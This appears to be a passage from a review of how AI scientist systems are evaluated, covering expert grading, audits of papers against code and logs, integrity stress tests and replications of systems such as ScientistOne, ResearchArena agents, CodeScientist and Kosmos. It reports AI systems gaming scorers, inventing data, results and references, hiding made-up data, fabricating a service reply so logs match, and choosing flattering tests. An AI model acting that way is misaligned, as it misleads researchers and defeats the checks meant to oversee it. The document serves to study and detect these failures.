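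The team then repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on the company's agent software, Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen solution or write its paper. Kirgis and colleagues report that it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. They give no grade from the paper's authors for this run, so it is better evidence for the list of failures than for the low scores.

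Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. With no successes in two attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 84%. The logs provide evidence beyond the grades, because they show similar mistakes in both projects and with both models. But both questions came from machine learning and required original methods, and agents may do better on more routine research.

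The graders were not blind, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Africa remarked, in a side note he said he would leave out of a formal review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. A blind reviewer could not have held that against it. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These are reasons for caution about the exact scores, but they matter less for specific objections, such as the objection that the measure of personality was circular, because other experts can check them. The team published the reviews but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's manuscript for the paper that was still unpublished.

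The study also had no human control group. The original researchers had spent months on their papers, and nobody asked another researcher to answer either question in six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, because they left resources unused and the graders objected to the choice of experiments rather than their number. That seems plausible for these two runs, but a comparison with people working to the same deadline would show how much of the gap is due to the agents.

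### Ideas before and after testing

Both studies graded complete papers, so a low score could come from a poor idea or from poor work on a good one. Researchers at Stanford separated these causes by having human experts carry out ideas from people and from a language model.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto began by comparing only the ideas of humans and AI, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one idea each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that the wording would not reveal who wrote them.

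Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 blind reviews of three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the AI system's own top choices, and AI ideas that one of the researchers had selected. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI system's top choices averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

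There were already reasons to be careful with this result. Most of the human writers had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own ideas. Reviewers' agreement on which ideas were good was 56%. Chance would give 50%, and conference reviewers agree more than this on finished papers. The reviewers' overall scores also had almost no correlation with their feasibility scores (0.10), so an idea could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out.

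For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system, and the researchers did not know which kind they had. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. On average, they spent 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Another 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers, with access to the code.

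The table shows the average scores for the same 43 ideas before and after testing.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After testing, the AI ideas lost their lead on all four measures, and the human ideas moved ahead. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, which stayed almost the same except for the overall score. With one average score per idea, however, none of these final differences was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better.

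Part of the fall may be due to luck in which ideas the researchers tested. The AI system's top choices led the human ideas on expected effectiveness by 0.38 points in the 2024 study, but by 1.17 among the 43 ideas in the second study. If the larger lead came from a few generous early reviewers, new reviewers would have reduced it even without any experiments. This could explain up to about two-fifths of the difference between the two groups' falls in effectiveness, leaving a drop of around one point unexplained. The experts also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, although reviewers rated the two groups' code quality equally.

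An idea's early rating can mislead because reviewers often judge how good the work would be if the method succeeded. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. Suppose one idea has a 20% chance of working and would deserve an 8 if it did, while another has a 60% chance and would deserve a 6. If a failed project deserves a 3, the first idea's expected score is 4.0 and the second's is 4.8, but a reviewer who assumes both will work will prefer the first.

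Testing also reveals problems that are hard to see in a proposal. After the experiments, reviewers commented much more on missing comparisons, unsuitable measures, high computing costs and methods that might not work elsewhere. One AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another had impressed an early reviewer with its plan to have native speakers judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judgement. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

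Early scores also did not predict well which individual ideas would succeed. The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the early scores may have had some value, but probably not much. This is a problem for any hypothesis generator that relies on similar ratings to choose which ideas to test. However, all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and experts may be better at predicting results in fields with more established theory.

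### Common findings and untested models

Short human projects can also score badly with expert graders, so a low score alone does not show that an AI system did worse than people would have. The executed human ideas averaged 3.97 overall on a scale where 6 means just above the acceptance threshold of a major conference, even though specialists had proposed them and other specialists had worked on them for weeks. The FARS average of 3.17 came from different reviewers and a slightly different scale, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

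The graders in all three studies had similar complaints: too few datasets, weak comparisons, and conclusions that went further than the results. The AI systems' starting ideas often looked promising, and the code usually ran. In the Stanford study, people ran the experiments, so some of these weaknesses must already have been in the AI system's plans. In the other two, the AI systems also chose and ran the experiments, which gave them many more chances to make mistakes.

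The results differ on writing and integrity. FARS did best on presentation, whereas the graders of the shadow evaluations found both papers hard to follow. Reviewers flagged integrity concerns in more than a quarter of the FARS papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in their agents' final papers. Helper agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Such checks may explain some of the difference, though two papers are too few to be sure.

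None of these grades covers the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not use Fable 5 in their first runs because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A limited search in early October 2026 found no results from these follow-ups and no comparable expert grading of GPT-6 Astra. A later paper on ideas, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), instead compares the overall range of AI ideas with the range in published papers, and doesn't test whether the ideas work.

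OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model of that name the best so far for software engineering. The agents in the shadow evaluations already handled the engineering well, so better engineering would not necessarily have raised their grades. They would have needed better judgement about which experiments to run and when to start again.

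## Audits of papers against their code, results and references

An audit compares each claim in a paper with its supposed basis, such as a publication database, a log file or the code. The FARS reviewers did some of this while grading. Other teams have made auditing their main task and published failure rates for several AI scientist systems.

### One claim, step by step

Meng and colleagues set requirements for citations, numbers, methods and conclusions, which they call Chain-of-Evidence. Their audit runs four checks on a finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth, which compares the paper's tables with the saved results.

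In an invented example, an AI scientist system writes: "Building on Okafor and Lind (2023), we trained a neural network on raw vibration recordings. It detects 91.2% of faulty bearings, five points more than the standard method." To check this claim, the auditor splits it into a citation, a description of a method, a number and a conclusion that depends on the number.

To check a reference, the auditor searches databases such as Semantic Scholar and CrossRef for the cited paper's identifier and title. A language model then compares the full entry with any near match, because a made-up title can be paired with a real identifier. Okafor and Lind's paper exists, so the reference passes, but this check would not reveal whether the paper is about an unrelated topic, such as gearboxes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they test only whether a reference exists, not whether it supports the sentence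 that cites it.

The auditor looks for 91.2 in the saved results and checks that the logs show a real training run. The number is there, so it passes this check too.

**The rerun.** The auditor runs the submitted code on the task's official scoring program. Five runs give an average of 88.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Some variation is normal, so Meng and colleagues allow a relative difference of

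max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|)

where s̄ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Here the allowance is 1.4%, and the reported figure is 3.2% above the average, so the claim fails. The auditor returns to the log and finds that 91.2 came from a side experiment with a different version of the network.

A reader checks the method section against the code. The section can leave out details, but it can't describe a fundamentally different algorithm. Here the code trains a neural network on raw recordings, as the paper says, so the description passes.

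**The rules of the task.** Finally, the auditor looks for code that raises the score without solving the problem. The task required a detector with few false alarms, but the scoring program counts only the faults detected. The submitted code reproducibly scores 88.4, but it sets its alarm threshold so low that it also flags most healthy bearings. The score is therefore nearly worthless as evidence that the code solves the task.

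The conclusion also fails. The standard method scored 86.2, so the gain is 2.2 points rather than five, and the false alarms probably account for that gain.

### Seventy-five papers from five systems

Meng and colleagues applied their four checks to their own system, ScientistOne, and to four open-source systems. All five used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system worked three times on each of five optimization problems from computer engineering, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions, and so produced 15 papers. The score check covers only 12 papers per system because it leaves out one problem whose score depends partly on hardware speed.

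| System | Score matched the rerun | Code broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

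Among the four other systems, as few as 42% of a system's papers passed the score check, up to 21% of its references were invented, and the method matched the code in 20% to 80% of its papers.

Some failures are more serious than others. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven score failures, the model writing the paper picked a figure from a side experiment, as in the bearing example. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing from the submission. Such a crash leaves a score unconfirmed but does not show that the system made it up.

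Many of the failures follow from how the systems work. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the language model's memory, whereas the systems that retrieved references from databases invented few or none. AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate stages. The writing stage receives no information about how the code solves the problem, so it describes plausible algorithms instead.

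AI Scientist-v2's results on rule-breaking and on method and code are weak evidence of how it normally behaves. The system was built for training machine learning models, and the team had to rewrite its instructions before it produced valid solutions to these problems. Much of the rule-breaking consisted of using the scoring program to tune settings, which the rewritten instructions had encouraged. Meng and colleagues advise readers to leave the system out of both comparisons.

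The auditors also built the best-scoring system and designed it to meet the standard the audit measures. Its results may still be right, since a system that fetches references from a database should invent fewer of them. But an outside team might have chosen other checks or worked harder to get the rival systems to work well.

Language models judged two of the four checks, rule-breaking and whether the method matched the code. People confirmed only a sample of the judgements about method and code, but they confirmed every failure flagged by the other three checks. Nobody systematically looked for failures that the audit missed.

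The audit missed at least two cases of cheating, both on a task that rewards arranging a table so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text. Three systems wrote programs that rearranged values within the table in a way the scoring program did not detect. Five model judges voted on each program. A majority flagged AI-Researcher's, but only two judges flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's. Meng and colleagues disclose this, but their results table still gives ScientistOne a zero where it arguably should have a one.

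The score check also covers only a paper's main result. For ScientistOne alone, the team traced 639 numerical claims to the experimental log, and 627 matched to within 5%. At that tolerance, a reported 91.2 would match a logged 88.4.

### ResearchArena's 117 papers

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University studied general-purpose coding agents instead of specialized research systems. They used Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with K2.5. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave each agent a computer science topic and short guidelines, and left it to choose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Each agent worked three times on each of 13 topics, which produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

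Two members of the team examined each paper along with its code and results. They focused on integrity because it is easier to judge objectively than novelty.

| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text did not match the artifacts | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
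| Planned work not carried out | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The first row covers numbers that differ from the saved results and settings or components that differ from the code. A paper with one misreported setting therefore counts the same as one whose results are entirely invented.

The second row includes real publications cited with the wrong authors or other incorrect details. It also gives the share of papers with at least one faulty reference, whereas Meng and colleagues counted individual references. If 5% of references were faulty and the faults were independent, 72% of papers with 25 references would contain at least one faulty reference (1 − 0.95²⁵). Kimi Code's 72% and DeepScientist's 21% therefore can't be compared directly.

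Codex's good record on integrity comes partly from attempting less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, against 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. A small study can be honest and still provide too little evidence to be useful. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time, about four hours per paper against 13 for Claude Code. When Codex repeated eight of the topics with eight faster graphics processors instead of one, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10.

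The team judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The judges knew that AI agents had written the papers, and they did not inspect any human papers in the same way. The audit alone therefore does not establish their claim that the work is far below that of human authors, although the low grades for FARS and in the shadow evaluations give it some support.

ResearchArena also compared reviews made with and without access to the papers' code and logs. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the manuscripts alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with its code and logs, and their average scores were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. Part of this gap may reflect the choice of reviewers, because Codex gave the papers an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave the same papers 5.69. The effect of access is clearer for one Kimi Code manuscript on data privacy. The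 Stanford reviewer gave it 5.30, not far below its average of 5.59 for accepted human papers, but all three agents gave it zero, the score reserved for fabricated or trivial work.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tests how much logs and code help a single language-model auditor decide whether a research project contains a methodological fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the study.

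### Missing records

An auditor may also have nothing to check a claim against. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, therefore use three verdicts: supported, drifted (the evidence contradicts the claim) and unverifiable (the records are not enough to decide). They audited their own system, XCIENTIST, and three others on three research tasks, checking whether the cited sources supported the idea, the code implemented it, and the experiments supported the conclusions.

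Their main measure, the claim drift rate, counts both drifted and unverifiable claims, which can mislead a reader who sees only the percentage. For example, on one task the auditors confirmed no mismatches between idea and code for the system InternAgent-1.5, but its drift rate for that comparison was 100% because all 16 claims were unverifiable.

The published counts for the three comparison systems add up to 344 checks, of which 172 were unverifiable and only 14 were confirmed mismatches. For XCIENTIST, 26 of 362 checks were unverifiable and three were confirmed mismatches. These figures mostly show that XCIENTIST kept better records, though its developers were again auditing their own product.

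A missing record is still a reason to withhold belief, because the reader can't check the system's account of what happened. Developers can fix missing records by saving more files, but to fix misreported experiments they have to change how the system writes papers.

### Tasks that cannot be completed honestly

Audits of finished papers find invented results but rarely show what led a system to invent them. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests systems in situations that put strong pressure on them to invent results. Its 33 research tasks contain hidden obstacles, such as an empty data file or a missing password for a required service. In the missing-data tasks, for instance, the only correct response is to stop and explain why the work cannot continue.

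Seven language models attempted each task once, with basic tools for running code and writing reports. People judged the 231 runs against checklists prepared in advance. They classed 36 runs (15.6%) as failures for clear misconduct and another 43 as flawed, meaning the work was poor but not dishonest. The study's headline figure of 34.2% includes both groups, so it is not a rate of misconduct.

Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed one task, GPT 5.2 failed two and Kimi 2.5 Pro failed 12. Results also varied with the type of obstacle. When a task required a tool or procedure that was unavailable, 95% of runs failed or were flawed, as did 81% when data were missing. No runs failed or were flawed on the tasks that gave models an incentive to look at test data or report only flattering measures.

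The original instructions forbade the models to stop, ask questions or report failure. Yang and colleagues removed these orders and repeated the missing-data tasks, with 63 runs under each version. The models completed the task with made-up data in 57% of runs with the orders and 56% without them, but the share of runs in which they hid the substitution fell from 21% to 3%. Developers can apparently make a system disclose made-up data more often by changing a few sentences in its instructions, although a report based on such data is still useless even with the disclosure.

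These counts contradict the claim in the study's abstract that all seven models generated data in the missing-data scenarios instead of acknowledging the problem. In more than two-fifths of the runs, the model did not complete the task with made-up data. The study also has only three tasks for each type of obstacle, and its authors did the judging without measuring how often they agreed. Because every task contained a trap, the 34.2% does not estimate how often a system goes wrong in ordinary research.

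### A typology of documented errors

The errors in this table come from real runs.

| Error | Example | What exposes it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reference | AutoResearchClaw cited a real 2013 paper under the made-up title "SGD with Momentum" | Database search | Meng and colleagues |
| Invented data | Claude 4.6 Sonnet received an empty file, reported 2,400 rows of sensor readings and drew up a maintenance schedule | Opening the data file | Yang and colleagues |
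| Invented results | Kimi Code wrote target scores into its code and added random variation to them | Reading the code | Zhang and colleagues |
| Exaggerated scale | Claude Code claimed tests on 87 programs, but the artifacts supported only 20 | Comparing text and results | Zhang and colleagues |
| Score from another version | AI Scientist-v2 reported 25.39, while its chosen solution had scored 22.79 | Rerun and log search | Meng and colleagues |
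| Wrong measure | AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Rerun | Meng and colleagues |
| Method absent from the code | ScientistOne described an evolutionary search guided by a language model, but its code followed fixed routing rules | Comparing text and code | Meng and colleagues |
| Gaming the scorer | AI-Researcher moved values between columns, which raised the score but corrupted the table | Reading the code and task rules | Meng and colleagues |
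| Undisclosed change of data | Agent Laboratory tested on part of a dataset and reported 71%, when 70% was the theoretical limit for the whole | Reading the code | *The More You Automate, the Less You See* |
| Choosing easy tests | AI Scientist-v2 took 47% of its tests from the easiest fifth when it could see the best known scores, and 18% when it could not | Many repeated runs | *The More You Automate, the Less You See* |
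| Explaining away an anomaly | Kimi 2.5 Pro treated a sudden jump in flame speed as a new type of combustion and never considered a measurement error | An expert reading the analysis | Yang and colleagues |
| Mistaking correlation for cause | Gemini 3.1 Pro credited advertising with a return of about 1,099%, although the company set its budgets according to earlier sales | An expert reading the analysis | Yang and colleagues |

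One check can miss an error that another catches. A rerun would probably not expose Kimi Code's invented results, because the code would generate similar numbers each time. The false title in AutoResearchClaw's bibliography came from a hand-compiled list supplied with the software, so a reference can fail a check even if no language model invented it.

Other errors come from how a result was chosen from several accurate results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested this by giving AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory five candidate studies and reversing their test scores, so that the study with the best training results had the worst test score. When selecting a study for publication, the systems still favoured high test scores. Test data can give a fair final measurement only if they weren't used to choose the study. An auditor needs the records of all five studies to notice the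 problem, because the published one may be accurate in every detail.

Logs can also be false. In one SciIntegrity-Bench task, the model Qwen3.5 had no access to a required online service, so it made up the service's reply, including a realistic message number. An auditor who compared the report with the saved reply would find that they matched. The strongest checks therefore use something outside the system's control, such as a publication database, the original data or a fresh run on a trusted scorer.

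### Accurate reports of poor research

Suppose the bearing system corrects its paper by reporting 88.4%, setting a sensible alarm threshold, rerunning the scorer and publishing the lower score that results. The paper would now pass the audit, because every reference exists and every number matches. But all the faulty bearings in the dataset came from one test machine and all the healthy ones from another. The detector would fail in a factory because the network has learned to tell the two machines apart by their hum.

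An audit can't find this error because the text, code and results agree. Someone has to ask whether the experiment tests what it is supposed to test, or try the detector on bearings from elsewhere. An audit also can't find a mistaken theory that fits the data collected so far, or a question that was not worth asking. The graders in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers for weaknesses of this kind, not for misreporting.

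A failed audit is usually more informative than a clean one. If an audit shows that a result was invented, the claim it supported loses its evidence, however good the rest of the paper is. A clean audit removes some reasons for doubt, but reviewers still have to judge the research itself.

### Comparison with human papers

None of these audits put human papers through the same checks, so their failure rates cannot show that AI systems make more errors than people do. ResearchArena included 200 human papers submitted to ICLR, but only the manuscript-only reviewer scored them. People do make some of the same mistakes, such as the loosely specified methods in social-science papers. Yang and colleagues also cite a collection of 100 fabricated citations found at NeurIPS 2025, but a rate can't be calculated from the collection alone, and AI tools may have produced many of the citations.

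To compare human and AI papers fairly, auditors would need papers on similar topics, with code and logs for both, and would have to check them without knowing which were which. Human authors often don't keep or release complete logs, so many of their claims might count as unverifiable. Under Wang and colleagues' measure, a careful scientist with incomplete logs could score worse than an AI system that records everything but chooses poor experiments.

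## Repeating the analysis or the experiment

A bearing detector that had only learned to tell two test machines apart would pass an audit as long as the paper reported its score accurately. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find the flaw, and their results would depend on what they changed.

A reproduction, such as the score reruns in the audit of ScientistOne and competing systems, would only produce the same score again. A replication can change the code, the data or the whole experiment, and each change can expose different problems.

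| What the checker does | What it can expose | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same code on the same data | Invented or miscopied numbers | Bugs in the code |
| Writes new code for the same data | Bugs and undisclosed choices | Lucky results and biased data |
| Runs the same code on more data of the same kind | Lucky results | Bugs and unfair comparisons |
| Collects data from another source | Findings peculiar to the original data | The explanation of the finding |

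The bearing detector would survive the first three checks and fail the fourth.

### An outside test of the first AI Scientist

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the original version of The AI Scientist, an early system that used a GPT-4o model from May 2024. They had no part in building it, so their study is an independent check of the developers' claims.

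The AI Scientist needed a good deal of preparation from the team, which gave it a research direction, a working program and two sample ideas. The direction was to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The program predicted film ratings from one small public dataset. The AI Scientist added ten ideas of its own.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. It wrote a manuscript about each of the other seven, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers.

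One of the AI Scientist's experiments that ran shows why reproducing a number is not enough to validate a result. Researchers often test a model by cross-validation, splitting the data into k parts and testing the model k times, each time on a part it was not trained on. A newer variant, e-fold cross-validation, uses fewer parts to save energy. The AI Scientist planned to compare the results for e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code left e at 2 throughout and did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The variant then appeared to perform better than the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because the variant is designed to save energy and can at best match the standard method's performance.

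The faulty program ran without crashing. The system wrote it in the first round of editing and didn't change it in the next four. Anyone who reran this program would have reproduced its faulty results. A programmer writing new code from the description would have varied e and probably noticed the discrepancy.

Another manuscript claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen. It did not address whether the one-second difference was just normal variation, which a few repeat runs would have shown.

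The study covers one topic, one dataset and one template, and a third-year undergraduate did the setup and coding. With 12 experiments, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 15% to 72%. Liu and colleagues still cite the results as independent evidence that autonomous systems can produce poor papers. The results support that claim, but the rates are weak evidence of how systems built on newer models perform.

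### From 19 discoveries to six

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI and tests its results through outside review and repetition. The researchers gave the system 57 papers about AI agents that act in simulated environments, along with examples of working code. It generated about 2,000 ideas, and an expert picked 50 and commented briefly on each.

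CodeScientist then tried five separate times to program and run each idea. These 250 runs cost an average of $4.23 and took just over two hours each, and 41% finished successfully. The system flagged an idea for human inspection if at least one of its runs gave an interesting result, which left 19 candidate discoveries.

Picking ideas this way selects some that succeeded only by chance. On average, about two runs per idea finished. If none of the ideas worked and each finished run had a 5% chance of looking like a success, about five of the 50 ideas would still look promising.

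Three outside researchers read the system's papers on the 19 candidates. Thirteen passed, meaning that most of the reviewers found them at least minimally sound and slightly new. One of the study's authors then examined the code and logs, reran the experiments with more samples, and rejected seven of the 13, leaving six.

| Why a candidate failed | Candidates | Passed by outside reviewers | Would a larger rerun expose it? |
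|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison, test or method was too simple | 6 | 3 | Usually not |
| The effect disappeared with more samples | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| The code did not carry out the described experiment | 2 | 1 | Sometimes |
| The paper gave too little detail | 1 | 0 | No |
| The purpose was unclear | 1 | 0 | No |

The three effects that disappeared had all won unanimous approval for both soundness and novelty. Only four of the eight candidates with such approval survived, compared with two of the five that passed with a split vote. The sample is tiny, but it shows no sign that agreement among people who had read only the papers helped predict which results would last.

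If the author's verdicts are correct, the outside reviewers passed seven of the 13 bad candidates, a false positive rate of 54%. Only six of the 13 candidates they passed, or 46%, were good. The study can't show how often the reviewers rejected good work, because the author vetoed candidates but did not try to rescue any.

More samples would not have removed every bad result. Four candidates claimed that an agent did better than one choosing its actions at random. Such a claim can hold in every repetition and still be uninteresting, because almost any sensible method beats random choice. Another candidate compared simulated environments built from templates with ones built by hand and found the two equally good. The program contained ready-made versions of both, so every rerun would have given the same answer.

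In another case, the system reported that an agent improved when it checked a graph of its own knowledge. The code built the graph, but neither of the two agents being compared used it, and both picked actions at random. A larger run might well have removed the apparent improvement, but someone would have had to read the code to explain it.

The separate attempts at each idea were also a modest replication, because the system wrote a new program each time. One surviving result was that a language model predicts simple facts about an environment, such as true-or-false values, better than facts expressed in text. The programs behind this result differed considerably but generally agreed. A bug in one program is unlikely to recur in the same form in several others, so their agreement is better evidence than repeated runs of a single program. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of them, so the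 same misinterpretation of the task could affect every program.

Jansen and colleagues call the six remaining results "candidate discoveries" because their checks may have missed a problem. A single line can make a long program misleading, and one of the system's developers did the checking. The results were also small advances, and people had helped to choose and improve the ideas. When the team ran 100 ideas in a pilot without human input, only two results passed an internal review.

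### Do the methods work elsewhere?

Four of CodeScientist's 19 candidates were claims that a new design beat ReAct, a standard design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. Three of these improvements were the effects that vanished in larger runs. The fourth, from an agent with a graph-based memory, held up in the author's check. These experiments were short and cheap, but they are direct evidence that an improvement found by an AI system can disappear under proper testing.

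*Athanor* (2026) describes a more recent case with a better result, in which four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. They started with the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base and tried to match the assistant version released by its developer. The table shows the scores on the tests used during development and on tests held out from development.

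| | Agents' version | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Development tests | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Held-out tests | 48.2 | 47.9 |

If the agents had only tuned their model to the development tests, it should have fallen behind the developer's version on the held-out tests. It kept pace, which suggests that the training improved the model more generally, but its lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that it was better. The held-out tests also check only the finished model, and the training recipe might not work on a larger or different model. Testing the recipe on other models is especially important because the agents rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct.

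### Checking Kosmos statement by statement

Repeating a whole study may not show which parts of it were right. Edison Scientific, a company whose researchers had earlier worked on Robin, therefore had experts check individual statements in the reports written by its system Kosmos. Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad question from a scientist. For up to 12 hours, it alternates between analyzing the data and searching the literature, then writes its reports.

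Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement without seeing the system's code or the papers it had cited. They marked a statement as supported if their own analysis or literature search agreed with it, and as refuted if they got a different result. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite answer.

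The counts below are worked out from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Checked | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The experts' method was stricter than a reproduction, because an expert who wrote a new analysis might avoid any bug in the system's code. But the experts mostly worked with the same data, so a high score for data analysis means that Kosmos usually described its dataset correctly, not that the same pattern exists in other patients or animals.

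Interpretations are harder to get right because the data often fit more than one explanation. In one project, Kosmos used genetic data to identify proteins that might affect scarring of the heart. Kosmos and human analysts each found 32 proteins that met the statistical threshold, and 31 were on both lists, with almost identical estimates of their effects. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects one of these proteins, SOD2, by disrupting a site where a small regulatory molecule binds, but current databases predict no such site at that position.

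In another project, on cooled mouse brains, Kosmos inferred that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more from scratch. Its dataset recorded the amounts present at a single moment, but researchers would have needed measurements over time to rule out new production.

Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable, and their evaluators found that it tends to overstate its claims. Errors in its premises could also explain much of the gap. An interpretation might depend on two data analyses and one statement from the literature, and fail if any of them is wrong. At the measured rates, and if the errors are independent, all three would be right 60% of the time (0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821), so even perfect reasoning from them would do little better than 57.9%.

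The figure for interpretations is very uncertain. With 19 statements, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 80%, and statements from the same report may share errors. The developer also chose the reports, and the main text doesn't explain what made them representative.

Each discovery that Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy of 79.4%, around five would be false. Readers need to know which ones, but Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably identify them. They also didn't test whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses.

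### When the same agent checks the claim

The Kosmos team also gave two findings about brain cells back to its data-analysis agent to test. The first was that a group of proteins surrounding the cells declines in Alzheimer's disease, with the decline speeding up at a particular point. The second was that ageing neurons in one region lose the proteins that keep a certain molecule off their surface. On the surface, that molecule would mark the neurons for immune cells to remove.

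For each finding, the agent analyzed the original data five more times and supported the claim every time. These runs show that the results do not depend on one particular piece of code, but they add little evidence about the biology because they all used the same measurements. The agent's instructions also included the claim, which might have encouraged it to look for confirmation.

As a more demanding test, the team then gave the agent data collected by other researchers. All five runs again supported each finding, although the effect in ageing mice was smaller than before. The team also tested the ageing claim on data from people with Alzheimer's disease, and four of five runs supported it. The new data for the protein claim came from a comparison of separate groups of cells, so the agent could confirm the decline but not the point at which it sped up.

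Five agreeing runs on one new dataset should count as roughly one replication. The agent's verdict also combines a calculation with a judgement about what the calculation means. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that can replace human judgement of AI output, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. The Kosmos checks fall between the two, because the new data came from outside the system but an agent from the same company decided whether the data supported the claim.

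### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders need enough information about an experiment to repeat it. In a survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues found that developers had released code for 83% of 24 working systems, but for only 38% had they released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices, and a trace records the steps the system took.

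Code alone is less useful for repeating an AI scientist system's study than for repeating an ordinary experiment, because the system may write a different program each time it runs. CodeScientist did so even when given the same plan. Mitchener and colleagues also warn that separate runs of Kosmos may not make the same discoveries. An outsider with only the system's code can produce another paper on the same question but may be unable to reconstruct the first one. If the second paper reaches a different conclusion, either paper could be wrong.

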